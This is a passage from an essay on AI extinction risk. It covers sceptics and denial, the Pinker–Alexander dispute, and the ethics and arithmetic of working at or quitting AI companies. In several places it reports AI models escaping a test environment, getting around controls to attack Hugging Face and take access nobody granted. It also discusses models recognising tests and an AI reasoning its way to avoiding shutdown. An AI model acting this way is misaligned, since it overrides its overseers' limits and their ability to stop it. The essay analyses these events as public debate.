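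That judgement is convincing if the public has to deliberate afresh about every model, but less so for a rule that a government makes once, such as a compulsory review before any training run above a certain size. Companies and investors also partly set the speed of the race, and pace is one of the things responsible innovation is supposed to govern. EPSRC could delay the balloon because the scientists needed its money. Frontier companies raise their own, so a government that wanted a similar power would have to control something else they need, such as advanced chips or a licence to operate, and use that control before the training run begins.

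## Doubt, denial and cynicism about AI risk

A government is unlikely to ration chips or license training runs to prevent a danger it thinks is imaginary, and many well-informed people think the danger of extinction from AI is imaginary or badly exaggerated. New evidence might change a sceptic's mind, but probably not that of someone in denial or a cynic who thinks warnings about AI are advertising. A fatalist already believes the warnings but does nothing about them.

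### Cohen's three forms of denial

The sociologist Stanley Cohen studied how governments, perpetrators and bystanders avoid facing atrocities. In *States of Denial* (2001), he distinguished three forms of denial by what the person refuses to accept.

- Literal denial rejects the fact itself, as when a government says that no massacre took place. Someone would be in literal denial about AI if he insisted that no model had ever broken out of a test environment, even after reading OpenAI's own report of such a case.
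- Interpretive denial accepts the fact but gives it a harmless meaning. A government might admit that it drove people from their homes and call this a population transfer. A manager might agree that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face but call it a routine bug, whatever the investigators find.
- Implicatory denial accepts the fact and its meaning, but not that anything follows from them. In 2023 the heads of the three leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement, reprinted in *AI #14*, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority". An executive who signed it and then left every budget and launch date as it was would be in implicatory denial.

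Whether the real signatories fit the last description depends on what they did next. Amodei would say he responded by building AI carefully, and he did eventually delay a training run.

It is easy to accuse an opponent of denial. In *Top Cybersecurity Expert Calls AI Doomers "F**king Stupid"*, Liron Shapira presents his dispute with the security researcher Marcus Hutchins as a case study in how denialists argue. Hutchins, who found the switch that slowed the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017, turned down Shapira's invitation to debate and blocked him. He later posted that he did not believe artificial superintelligence was physically possible. That does look like literal denial, since brains are physical objects and nobody has shown that human ones are the best possible. But people can have good reasons to avoid a debate with a hostile host, and Hutchins has also made a video with a reasoned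 complaint, that fear of AI doom distorts priorities in cybersecurity.

### What would change your mind?

A fairer way to tell scepticism from denial is to ask people what they would expect to see in the next year or two if the danger were real, write down their answers, and check them later. The time limit matters because anyone who accepts only a catastrophe as evidence will learn too late. A sceptic might have said in 2024 that she would start to worry if models gained unauthorised access or hid their actions from testers, and if so, she should be more worried now.

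Many sceptics pass this test at least in part. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, who thinks the extinction risk exaggerated, admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become and did not foresee how recklessly companies would release them, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家* (2026). In *Existential Risk?*, published by the training company DeepLearning.AI, a sceptic likens fear of AI to old scares about elevators causing brain fever, but also accepts a duty to keep an open mind because some respected colleagues disagree. (An open mind is easier to promise than a list of evidence that would change it.)

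Some people who are sure of doom treat a model's bad behaviour as proof of danger and its good behaviour as proof that it is hiding something. Suspicion of good behaviour is reasonable, because models can recognise tests. But anyone sure of doom should still be able to name something that would reassure them, such as a reliable way to read a model's aims from its internal workings.

### AI as a normal technology

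The most developed sceptical case is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, and think people can remain in control throughout.

In their argument about speed, they treat inventing a method, making useful products with it and changing how organisations work as separate steps. Early electric motors did little for factories until owners rebuilt their workshops around them, which took several decades. Hospitals and courts will probably be slow to adopt AI too, because mistakes there can do serious harm and staff have to learn what a system gets wrong.

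AI companies can adopt new models much faster than hospitals can, because they can use a model in their own research as soon as it is ready. METR already credits AI with a good part of Anthropic's recent speed-up. Slow adoption elsewhere also does not protect against accidents during testing, which is when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can control a machine without outwitting it. Engineers can limit a system to the access its task requires, monitor what it does, and install automatic cut-offs, so that even an intelligent system has little power. OpenAI had controls of this kind, and its models got around them. A defender of their view could answer that OpenAI missed warnings a competent operator would have acted on, so the attack shows bad engineering more than uncontrollable machines. That answer is plausible, and close to Robinson's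 complaint about the company, but it leaves open whether good engineering could contain a model that finds vulnerabilities faster than engineers can fix them.

Some sceptics are unconvinced by the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that is told to make paperclips and turns everything, including people, into paperclips. They argue that nobody would give a system that much power before it had proved itself in smaller jobs, and that one that misread its instructions so badly would fail at those. Their critics worry about a system that understands it is being tested and behaves well until the test is over.

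Narayanan and Kapoor have also agreed that their view of AI as a normal technology would not apply to strong artificial general intelligence if companies built and deployed it in the near future. They said so in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which they wrote with Kokotajlo and others who expect much faster progress.

### Pinker against Alexander

Pinker is more dismissive. In September 2026 Scott Alexander, who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 20 percent, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined, calling such debates a spectator sport, and gave his reasons in an open letter in the magazine *Quillette*.

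One of Pinker's objections to doom scenarios is that they treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that his argument needs no more precise definition of intelligence. He also reviewed Pinker's record. Gary Marcus, another critic of AI, had noticed that early models could not work out how many trophies were on a table after someone added one to two. In 2022 Pinker guessed that larger models would keep making such mistakes, but GPT-4 soon got the sum right. By the autumn of 2026, Alexander writes, an unreleased OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about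 the equations of fluid flow. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #189* reports that OpenAI then published solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, using an average of three hours of computing on each. Even if some of the proofs contain errors, elementary blunders are no longer evidence that the technology has stalled.

Alexander adds that a model's abilities tend to rise together. He cites research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explained about 80 percent of the variation in models' benchmark scores. This counts against Pinker's view that skills are separate, though a comparison of existing models can't show how far the common factor will rise. Alexander also recalls a 2017 joke paper which argued that machines can never be larger than people because there are so many ways of being large.

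Pinker's point about experiment is stronger. Mathematicians don't need laboratories, so a long list of proofs by an AI doesn't show that it could work out how a new drug behaves in the body without experiments. Hacking is a more worrying case, because an AI can experiment on software very quickly and learn from each failure.

Pinker also says that doom scenarios confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate. He has held this view for years, and *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* (2022) quotes him mocking the idea that a tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". Critics there replied that he had overlooked instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to require the same means. For example, an AI whose only goal is to win a chess tournament would play better with more computers and couldn't win if someone switched it off. It would therefore have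 a reason to acquire computers and avoid being switched off, even with no wish to dominate.

The journalist Jesse Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, sees the Hugging Face attack as a small example of agents pursuing a task single-mindedly and without malice. One agent told another to go ahead only if it would accept "permadeath", so they don't seem to have valued their own survival much. They still took access that nobody had given them.

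Steven Pinker complained in 2023 that people who fear extinction reason through one dubious assumption after another (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, 2023). *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, by the philosopher Leonard Dung, sets out such a chain in four steps. It argues that by 2100 people will be able to build AI capable of disempowering humanity, that someone will build it if they can, that some of it will be misaligned because alignment is hard, and that misaligned AI will try to take power because power helps with most goals. A reader who gives each step a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets a total probability of 24 percent (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). At 50 percent for each step, the total is about 6 percent. Pinker is right that probability falls quickly over a long chain of assumptions, but even fairly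 strong doubts about every step don't bring the risk close to zero.

*If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, The Argument's critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reaches a similar position. The reviewer criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for leaving important premises undefended but can't call those premises fatally flawed.

Other sceptics point to past predictions of catastrophe that failed. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming among the disasters that were supposed to end civilisation and haven't. It finds almost no popular fear of this kind during the Industrial Revolution, or even when trains and electric lights were changing daily life, and suggests that it may be a modern cultural habit. A run of false alarms is a reason to be wary of the next one, but it is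 weak evidence about extinction, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction. The essay itself says that each prediction needs to be judged on its own reasoning.

Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, thinks AI may already have reached something like general intelligence. But in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, he told Yascha Mounk that extinction by AI is "a made-up risk" made prominent by science fiction, and compared it to an alien invasion. The comparison is not a close one, because several large companies are trying to build advanced AI and nobody is trying to bring about an alien invasion.

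The sceptics still share some of the other side's practical worries. IT之家 reports that Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unrestrained AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight, accountability and human control.

### What 4,000 researchers worry about

Sceptics can also point out that most AI researchers don't name extinction as their main worry. A University College London team surveyed more than 4,000 of them in industry, academia and government, across more than 90 countries. The survey included the open question "What worries you most about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand, and Karanam, who did most of the sorting, published the results in autumn 2025.

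| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |

Existential risk came sixteenth, with roughly 126 answers, and more researchers complained about hype. The full list adds up to about 137 percent, so an answer could apparently count under several headings. Existential risk and alignment together therefore account for at most 7.4 percent.

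The London team's survey is good evidence that extinction doesn't dominate researchers' thinking. It can't show that they consider extinction unlikely, because nobody asked them how likely it was. The typical researcher in AI Impacts' 2022 survey put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5 percent, and someone could give that answer and still worry most about misinformation.

Karanam gives no response rate, so readers can't tell whether worried researchers were more or less likely to reply. She also acknowledges that sorting the answers required subjective judgement. The survey predates the Hugging Face attack and the resignations of 2026, so the share of answers in each category may have changed since.

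### Are the warnings marketing?

Some cynics say that extinction warnings advertise AI products by making them seem powerful enough to be worth paying for. Others say large companies want strict rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) makes a subtler version of the complaint. It argues that the industry has spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand, and that optimists and doomers both promote the technology's power. It cites the linguist Emily Bender, who objects that the media treat insiders as experts and confine critics to a "sceptics box". It adds that the technology companies may now believe the myth themselves. If so, their warnings are sincere, and the complaint is about whom journalists listen to.

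The charge of insincerity fits some people better than others. The chief executives gave up almost nothing by signing a one-sentence statement, and companies seeking huge sums from investors gain when people think their product is powerful. But the charge doesn't fit Coxon, who gave up his Anthropic shares. Marketing also can't explain where the idea came from, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom set it out at length in *Superintelligence* (2014), before any company had a chatbot like ChatGPT to sell. In the London survey, people in academia gave existential risk as an answer about as often as people in industry did, whereas a sales pitch would presumably be more common in industry.

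Mowshowitz argues that companies trying to spread the extinction story would not discourage their own employees from telling it. This is a fair point, but a company might want its chief executive to speak gravely about the power of AI but not want an engineer to call the company reckless. Its restrictions on staff would then be a way to control how the story is told.

The regulatory version of the charge does not fit well with what companies have asked for. Anthropic's draft federal law would have overridden state laws and given the government only a narrow power to halt training. That looks like self-interest, but it favours light rules over heavy ones. The alarm has also brought the companies trouble they are unlikely to have wanted. Mowshowitz reports that by October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, California's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI,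 and a legal group was suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

Cynicism becomes closed to evidence when cynics take every act as confirmation. If a researcher who keeps her shares must be greedy and one who gives them up must want attention, nothing a researcher does could count as sincere. Even a proven motive would only affect how far to trust someone's word. It wouldn't show where an argument such as Dung's goes wrong.

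### Doubt can be useful to someone too

People who play down AI risk can also have a financial interest in doing so. Singal criticises a *New York Times* column in which the computer scientist Cal Newport traced apocalyptic talk to the Rationalists, a subculture devoted to clear thinking, and contrasted them with calmer figures such as Jensen Huang. Singal notes that Huang has more reason than anyone to oppose a panic, because he runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies train on. Singal discloses that he donates to effective altruism, the charity movement from which many AI safety advocates come.

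Tobacco companies and fossil fuel interests delayed regulation by promoting doubt about the science. In *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018), Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risk, argued that AI companies could have the same incentive. He expected the tactic to work well because superintelligence is an uncertain subject and there are plenty of genuine sceptics to quote, though he thought most of the scepticism he saw at the time was honest.

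AI money has since entered politics. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, backed out of a second $25 million donation to Leading the Future, a political fund that supports industry-friendly candidates, according to news collected by Shapira in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* (2026). In October, Mowshowitz wrote that opponents of the new alarm were relying mainly on personal attacks against anyone linked to AI safety, especially effective altruists. He supports the people under attack, so he isn't neutral. If he is right, opponents are relying more than Baum expected on cynicism about the scientists, and less on doubt about their work.

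Baum's argument is not a reason to dismiss a particular sceptic, because a lobbyist quoting Narayanan and Kapoor does not make their reasoning better or worse.

### "Someone will build it anyway"

Fatalists about AI often reason in four steps:

1. If I refuse to help build it, someone else will do my job.
2. So someone will build it whatever anyone does.
3. So the outcome will be the same whatever anyone does.
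4. So I may as well carry on.

The claim that someone else will do the work if one person refuses is often close to true, but it doesn't follow that the work can't be stopped. Suppose 200 engineers could do a certain job. Each could truthfully say that another would take it if she refused. The work would still stop if all 200 refused, or if the authorities enforced a law against it.

Dung gives a better argument for inevitability, based on incentives and the difficulty of coordinating. He means it as a warning, though others can use it as an excuse. But people create incentives and can change them, and they have held back some dangerous technologies before. An observer quoted by Mowshowitz says that at a Senate hearing in autumn 2026, one senator asked whether Congress should simply make self-improving AI illegal. Predicting inevitability also helps make it true, because each company can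 cite its rivals' progress as its reason to hurry.

Even if someone eventually builds superintelligence, the outcome may depend on when and how carefully they build it. Fatalism is justified only if neither matters, but another ten years might give researchers time to solve alignment.

Pinker has argued that warnings about existential threats encourage fatalism. *A detailed critique of one section of Steven Pinker's* chapter on existential threats disputes this, partly because writers on extinction also give reasons for hope.

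### Reasons to carry on as before

Denial, cynicism and fatalism rest on incompatible beliefs, but an engineer can use any of them to justify changing nothing. He may tell himself the danger isn't real, or that it is the safety team's business. When a colleague resigns in protest, he can say she wanted attention. If he later believes her, he can say the company would just replace him if he quit. Each excuse answers a different objection, so when one fails he can switch to another.

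Scepticism can also justify continuing to build AI, but only if the doubt is strong enough. Someone who is 95 percent sure that AI won't kill everyone still believes there is a one in twenty chance that it will. To keep building it with a clear conscience, she would need another reason, such as a belief that her own work doesn't add to the danger or that the benefits are worth the risk.

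## Is it wrong to take part in building what might kill everyone?

An engineer who sees a one in twenty chance that AI will kill everyone may defend her job by saying that her work makes the disaster less likely. Some critics think the job is wrong even if she is right about that. Their argument has four premises:

1. Building ever more capable AI carries a serious chance of mass death.
2. The people exposed to that chance have not consented to it.
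3. It is wrong to contribute to such a risk without the consent of the people exposed.
4. This job contributes to it.

The argument does not depend on anyone having bad motives. Antonin notes in *Good people refuse to do bad things* (2026) that Coxon did not call Anthropic evil. Coxon told the *Wall Street Journal* that Anthropic's safety work was sincere. His criticism was that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners".

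### Is the risk serious, and has anyone agreed to it?

Many people who know the field give high estimates of the risk. The Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks extinction within a decade is more likely than not, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* (2026). The alignment researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". Mowshowitz quotes him in *AI #194* but warns readers not to treat such predictions as assurances.

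Safety regulators treat far smaller risks as serious. Britain's Health and Safety Executive regards a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year as roughly the most that an industry may impose on a member of the public. Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent within a decade is about 1 percent a year, a hundred times that limit. Even a ten-year risk of one in a thousand would be at the limit. The comparison is imperfect, because industrial risks can be estimated from past accidents and the risk of extinction can't. But a researcher who wants to reject the first premise has to be almost certain that AI is safe.

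A deontological bar is a rule that people must not break even for a good result. *Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs* argues that whether someone breaks such a rule depends on what she believes she is doing. On this view, a pretraining researcher who sincerely thinks the danger is negligible does nothing wrong, while a colleague who does the same work and puts the risk at 10 percent may be breaking the rule. This seems unfair to the colleague who took the trouble to find out. A lorry driver who never checks his brakes can't excuse a crash by saying he believed they worked, and AI staff have had more chance than almost anyone to check the danger. Safety researchers have the least excuse, since companies hire them because of it.

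The second premise is hard to deny. Using a chatbot doesn't amount to agreeing to superintelligence, and most of the people at risk can't vote in the countries where the leading companies operate. But no society requires everyone's consent to every risk. If it did, nobody could build a dam or fly an aeroplane over a town. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a more workable test in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He thinks people may expose someone to a risk if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Road traffic roughly passes this test, because most people both create the danger and benefit from travelling.

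AI might pass too, if it cured diseases for everyone, but its benefits are not currently shared that way. *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a complaint by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, that the leading companies' plans for sharing the gains focus on their own countries and include nothing enforceable for the rest of the world. Under such plans, a farmer in Malawi would face the same risk of extinction as a shareholder in San Francisco but have no claim on the profits.

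A safety researcher needs less consent for her part in the work, much as people don't have to ask their neighbours before putting out a fire that threatens the whole street. This defence holds only to the extent that her work reduces the danger.

### Can adding a risk be right if it lowers the total?

The third premise is too strict. A fire crew may burn the ground between a forest fire and a village so that the forest fire runs out of fuel. The crew's own fire could escape and destroy the village. The crew doesn't ask each resident for permission, but most people would think it was right to light the fire if doing so made every house safer. A capability researcher who believes that her company's lead protects everyone sees herself in the same position as the crew.

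The fire service, though, acts for the public, which can dismiss its chief, whereas no public has asked an AI company to reach superintelligence first. The crew also did not start the forest fire, but an AI company has partly caused the danger it hopes to reduce, because its progress pushes its rivals to hurry. Critics would say that it is doing the same wrong as its rivals, even if it promises to do it more carefully.

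In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin thinks that most people would still want to riot if Anthropic explained that it added little to the risk because other companies were already endangering everyone's lives. This is a guess about public opinion, but it fits how people usually judge such excuses. For example, few people would excuse a drunk driver just because the road was already full of drunk drivers.

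The third premise therefore needs an exception for acts that lower the risk to the people exposed. It is still disputed whether lowering the risk is enough, or whether the person acting also needs some authority to act on behalf of those people.

It is easier to establish that a pretraining researcher's job contributes to the risk, because she makes models more capable every day. Extinction is so large a harm that even a small share of the risk matters. Suppose 10,000 people do capability work across the industry and together create a 10 percent chance of extinction. An equal share of that risk is one in 100,000, which, with eight billion people alive, comes to 80,000 expected deaths per worker. The difference she makes could be much smaller than her share if someone else would do her job, but that is a separate causal question about what happens when people leave.

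For safety staff, the answer depends on the task. Joe Carlsmith left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic to help design the character and written principles of its model, Claude. His work could make Claude less dangerous, but it probably also makes Claude a better product. A researcher who looks for signs that a model is deceiving its testers contributes less to the race, unless managers use her results to justify an earlier launch.

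### George the chemist

Bernard Williams described a similar choice in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George has a doctorate in chemistry, poor health and small children, and he can't find work. His wife has to support them all, which is hard on the family. An older colleague can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't take it because he opposes such weapons. The colleague replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the job will go to a chemist without such scruples who will push the research much harder.

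Utilitarians judge an act by its overall consequences, so they would normally tell George to accept, since his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive more slowly. Williams thought this answer ignored George's integrity, by which he meant acting from the commitments that make him the person he is. It makes George as responsible for what his rival would do as for what he does himself, and it asks him to set aside the convictions he has built his life around whenever other people's plans change which act has the best consequences.

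One could object that George is being self-indulgent, because he avoids making weapons himself while strangers may die from weapons he could have delayed. Williams replied in *Utilitarianism and Moral Self-Indulgence* (1976) that this objection is fair if George mainly cares about being the sort of man who doesn't make weapons. But if he is thinking about the people the weapons would kill, his concern is for them, and it is wrong to call it vanity. There is the same difference between feeding a man because he is hungry and feeding him in order to feel generous.

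Of the people who resigned in 2026, O'Callahan is the most like George. He felt he had to leave Google DeepMind, although he expected his departure to change very little. A capability researcher has a weaker case for staying than George would have had for taking the job. George could do good simply by being less enthusiastic than his rival, but an AI company pays its researchers to work fast, and a researcher who secretly worked slowly would be deceiving the company.

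A safety researcher's integrity may be a reason to stay. If she has organised her life around preventing an AI catastrophe, resigning to avoid complicity could betray that commitment. But integrity doesn't show which commitments are good, since a man devoted to building superintelligence whatever the risk has integrity too.

Williams also did not think that integrity always outweighs other considerations. In a companion case, a traveller called Jim finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to release nineteen if Jim shoots one. Williams thought Jim should probably do it, but objected to anyone finding the choice easy. If saving nineteen lives can justify a killing, a real reduction in the chance of extinction could presumably justify a researcher taking a job at an AI company. But the researcher would need good evidence that the job would reduce that chance, whereas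 Jim could see the people he would save.

### Pretraining, safety research and cleaning

Complicity is moral responsibility for contributing to a wrong that others commit or that a group commits together. Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), starts from harms so large that hardly anyone makes a difference to them. More than a thousand Allied bombers attacked Dresden in February 1945, and about 25,000 people died. If any one crew had stayed at home, the firestorm would still have destroyed the city. So if people are responsible only for the difference they make, almost none of the airmen were responsible for the destruction. Kutz concludes that people are accountable for what a group does when they intentionally take part in it, even if their contribution doesn't change the outcome.

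His principle covers harm that a group causes unintentionally as well as harm it aims at, so AI researchers can't defend themselves by saying they don't want anyone to die. A pretraining researcher intends to help build the model, and she can't excuse herself by saying that other applicants would take her job. The cleaner at the same company intends to clean the offices. He helps run the building, but it would be a stretch to say that he takes part in training the model.

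The safety researcher is a difficult case for Kutz because whether she takes part in a release depends largely on her intention. She does if she tests a model so that the company can release it, but may not if she is looking for grounds to stop the release. Yet she might write the same report in both cases, and her managers would use it the same way.

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin give a more detailed method in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They ask how bad the main wrong is, how much the accomplice contributed, how far she shared the wrongdoers' purpose, and how responsible she is for her own act, which depends on whether she acted freely and knew what she was contributing to. Her contribution counts for more if it is central, close to the final wrong, hard to reverse or part of the planning. Someone who acted under threat, or who couldn't have known, bears little blame however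 much she contributed.

| Factor | Pretraining researcher | Safety researcher | Cleaner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badness of the wrong | A chance of everyone's death | The same | The same |
| Freedom | High, since other employers want her | High | Often low, since he may badly need the wages |
| Knowledge | Knows what the model is for and has heard the warnings | Knows the danger best, because it is her subject | May know only what is in the news |
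| Contribution | Central, since no model exists without her stage, and she may help plan the next one | Mixed, since she may reduce the danger, but a launch may depend on her report | Slight and remote |
| Shared purpose | Usually wants the more capable model | Wants a safe model, and may also want her company to win | Wants to be paid |

On these factors, the pretraining researcher is deeply involved and the cleaner is barely involved. The safety researcher is as free and knows as much as the pretraining researcher, so her case depends on what she contributes. Her participation is easier to justify if her team can delay a launch, because she may then be reducing the wrong.

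The method assumes that someone has committed a wrong, though. If an AI company is justified in building its models, its staff have nothing to be complicit in. Theories of complicity can explain how blame spreads through a company, but a separate argument is needed to show that the company is doing wrong. The pretraining researcher also may not be an accomplice at all, because if building the model is the wrong, she is one of the people committing it.

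Lepora and Goodin also think complicity can be the right choice on balance. Lepora worked as a doctor for Médecins Sans Frontières, which treated Rwandan refugees in Zaire after the 1994 genocide. Men who had organised the killing controlled many of the camps and used the aid to strengthen their hold. The charity's French section left in late 1994, while other sections stayed longer because the refugees needed doctors. A safety researcher could likewise admit that she is somewhat complicit in the race and still believe she should stay. She would have a duty to keep her contribution to the race as small as she can.

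### "We are the good ones, so we must lead"

Several well-known writers disagreed over these questions in the autumn of 2026. In his essay against SURA, Alexander listed the assumptions that might make the strategy sensible, including that racing to superintelligence is "deontologically evil", or forbidden whatever its results. Mowshowitz says he isn't a deontologist, but he agrees that building something that might kill everyone seems evil in that sense. He adds that SURA could be a good idea even if Alexander were right to reject every assumption on the list.

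In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) used Alexander's earlier ethics against him. Alexander had distinguished asymmetric weapons such as logical argument, which work better for people who are right, from symmetric ones such as violence, which work equally well for anyone. Buterin's own rule, drawn from the Golden Rule and Kant, is to treat other people in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. He says that Alexander's fallback plan, in which careful companies build up a lead and then use it to make AI safe, is the opposite of these ideals. He finds the plan gentler in tone than a belligerent post by an American technology entrepreneur but practically the same, because both amount to saying that powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should build it first.

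But every company can say this about itself. According to EconoTimes, Buterin argues that if several adopt the plan, the result is a race. Each careful company then starts to see the others' speed or weaker safeguards as a threat. Buterin also suspects that most human conflicts are between sides that each have good reason to think they are right. If so, sincerity on both sides doesn't prevent conflict.

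Buterin's argument is convincing against the rule "build first if you think you are the most careful", since almost everyone thinks they are. It has less force against a narrower rule, such as "seek an agreement to stop, and support the most careful company only if the others refuse". If everyone followed that rule, they would all seek an agreement and probably get one. Kant's test has always had this difficulty, because its result depends on how people word the rule. But the narrower rule still leaves each company to decide for itself whether the talks have failed and which company is the most careful.

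Alexander gave much the same answer on X, in a passage quoted by Ben Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. His first choice is a pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies that take alignment most seriously. If both fail, he doesn't think the better side should surrender. He votes for Democrats, whom he considers the lesser of two evils, and wouldn't ask good citizens to stop. He wouldn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army, or one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. He also stays on Twitter, although he hates it, because bad people would dominate it if the good ones left. (Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, objects that a company could halt for a limited time and resume if nobody followed, which is hardly surrender.)

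Pace thinks these comparisons leave out that the lesser evil is building the same deadly thing. In one comparison he offers instead, drug cartels in Mexico are arming to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens arms itself to do so first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped one group should reward the other or arrest it too. In another, a country stockpiles enough nuclear weapons to threaten human extinction so that it can seize power before a worse country does. In the last and plainest example, a company that works on AI safety switches to building a doomsday device because it considers its people more upstanding than a competitor's and slightly smarter about safety.

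Pace's examples fit the argument from imposed risk better than voting does, since a vote for the Democrats doesn't put the whole world in danger. Nuclear deterrence is Alexander's closest comparison, because it endangers bystanders who never agreed to it. But Samin points out that two countries with nuclear weapons have good reason not to use them, while AI companies have commercial reasons to keep making their systems more powerful.

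Pace's examples have weaknesses too. A government can arrest both militias, but Alexander is asking what to do when nobody can stop the other AI companies. If AI researchers could stop them all, he would want them to, since a general pause is his first choice. The doomsday device example also builds in much of what is in dispute, because nobody would build such a device for its benefits, whereas many people at AI companies think the most likely result of their work is good.

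### Would they still disagree if they agreed on the odds?

Suppose everyone accepted that the chance of extinction was 20 percent if careful people left the AI companies and 15 percent if they stayed. Alexander would want them to stay. Someone who still told them to leave would believe that saving an expected 400 million lives (5 percent of eight billion) can't justify taking part. Learning more about AI wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because it is a moral one.

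Few people in the 2026 exchange clearly hold that position. Mowshowitz asks for a very good reason to keep building, so a large and well-supported reduction in risk might satisfy him. If the figures were reversed, with a 15 percent risk if careful people left and 20 percent if they stayed, Alexander would lose his main reason for opposing calls to quit. Much of his dispute with Mowshowitz and Pace is therefore about probabilities. They differ over how likely AI is to kill everyone, whether careful companies make that less likely, and whether a company that stopped would hand the lead to a worse one.

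Even if people agreed on the numbers, they would still have to decide whether a person is responsible for a disaster that would have happened without her, as Kutz asks, and whether someone like Williams's George may refuse a job when refusing makes things worse. They would also still disagree about whether an honest mistake about the risk excuses someone who helped cause a disaster.

Buterin's objection belongs partly in each group. It raises the factual question of how far a company can trust its own estimate of its virtue, and the company's record of kept and broken promises is evidence on that. It also raises the moral question of whether the company may stake everyone's life on that estimate without asking them. Better alignment research could make the odds more acceptable, but people still wouldn't have consented to the risk. An international vote or treaty could come closer to getting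 their consent, even if the odds stayed the same.

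## Does leaving or protesting change what a company builds?

A resignation can change what an AI company builds by depriving it of labour or by pressing its managers to act differently. Researchers can roughly estimate the effect of the lost labour. The effect of pressure is harder to judge because the evidence comes from a few well-known campaigns, mostly at Google and OpenAI, and the companies later reversed some of their concessions.

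### How much work does one researcher take with her?

When a researcher leaves, a company loses only the part of her work that nobody else makes up, so it loses less labour if she is easy to replace. Progress slows by less than the loss of labour would suggest, because computing power limits how many experiments the remaining staff can run and managers will drop the least promising projects first.

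This example uses invented numbers. Suppose 2,000 researchers across the frontier companies do capability work, 30 percent of an average leaver's work goes undone, and each 1 percent loss of labour slows progress by 0.3 percent. One researcher is 0.05 percent of the workforce, so her departure cuts the industry's labour by 0.015 percent (0.05 × 0.3) and slows progress by 0.0045 percent (0.015 × 0.3). Over a year, that is a delay of about 0.016 days, or 24 minutes.

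Suppose also that a full year's delay would give safety researchers enough time to cut the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. Each year she stays away would then cut that chance by about 4.5 in ten million, through a 24-minute delay that her managers would never notice. With eight billion people alive, that reduction would save an expected 3,600 lives, which is a great deal for one person's decision.

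Now suppose her resignation makes the news and raises the chance of a one-year pause by one in 10,000. The risk falls by a further one in a million, about twice the reduction from the loss of her labour. The pressure from her resignation has the larger effect if it makes such a pause more likely by more than one in 22,000. This threshold doesn't depend on how much a year's delay reduces the risk, because both figures assume the same benefit. Nobody can measure so small a change in the chance of a pause, and it could even be negative if resignations made companies more secretive or took away the people most likely to argue for one. So the example shows only that pressure could easily matter more than labour.

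### Rare skills, group departures and lost safety work

The result changes a good deal with the person who leaves and the number who go with her.

| Who leaves | Further assumptions | Delay per year | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One average capability researcher | As above | 0.016 days | Falls by 4.5 in ten million |
| One exceptional capability researcher | She does ten times the average, and nobody makes up 80 percent of it | 0.44 days | Falls by 120 in ten million |
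| 200 capability researchers at once | Nobody makes up 60 percent of their work | 6.6 days | Falls by 1,800 in ten million |
| One safety researcher | She is one of 200 who together cut the risk by one percentage point | None | Rises by 45 in ten million |

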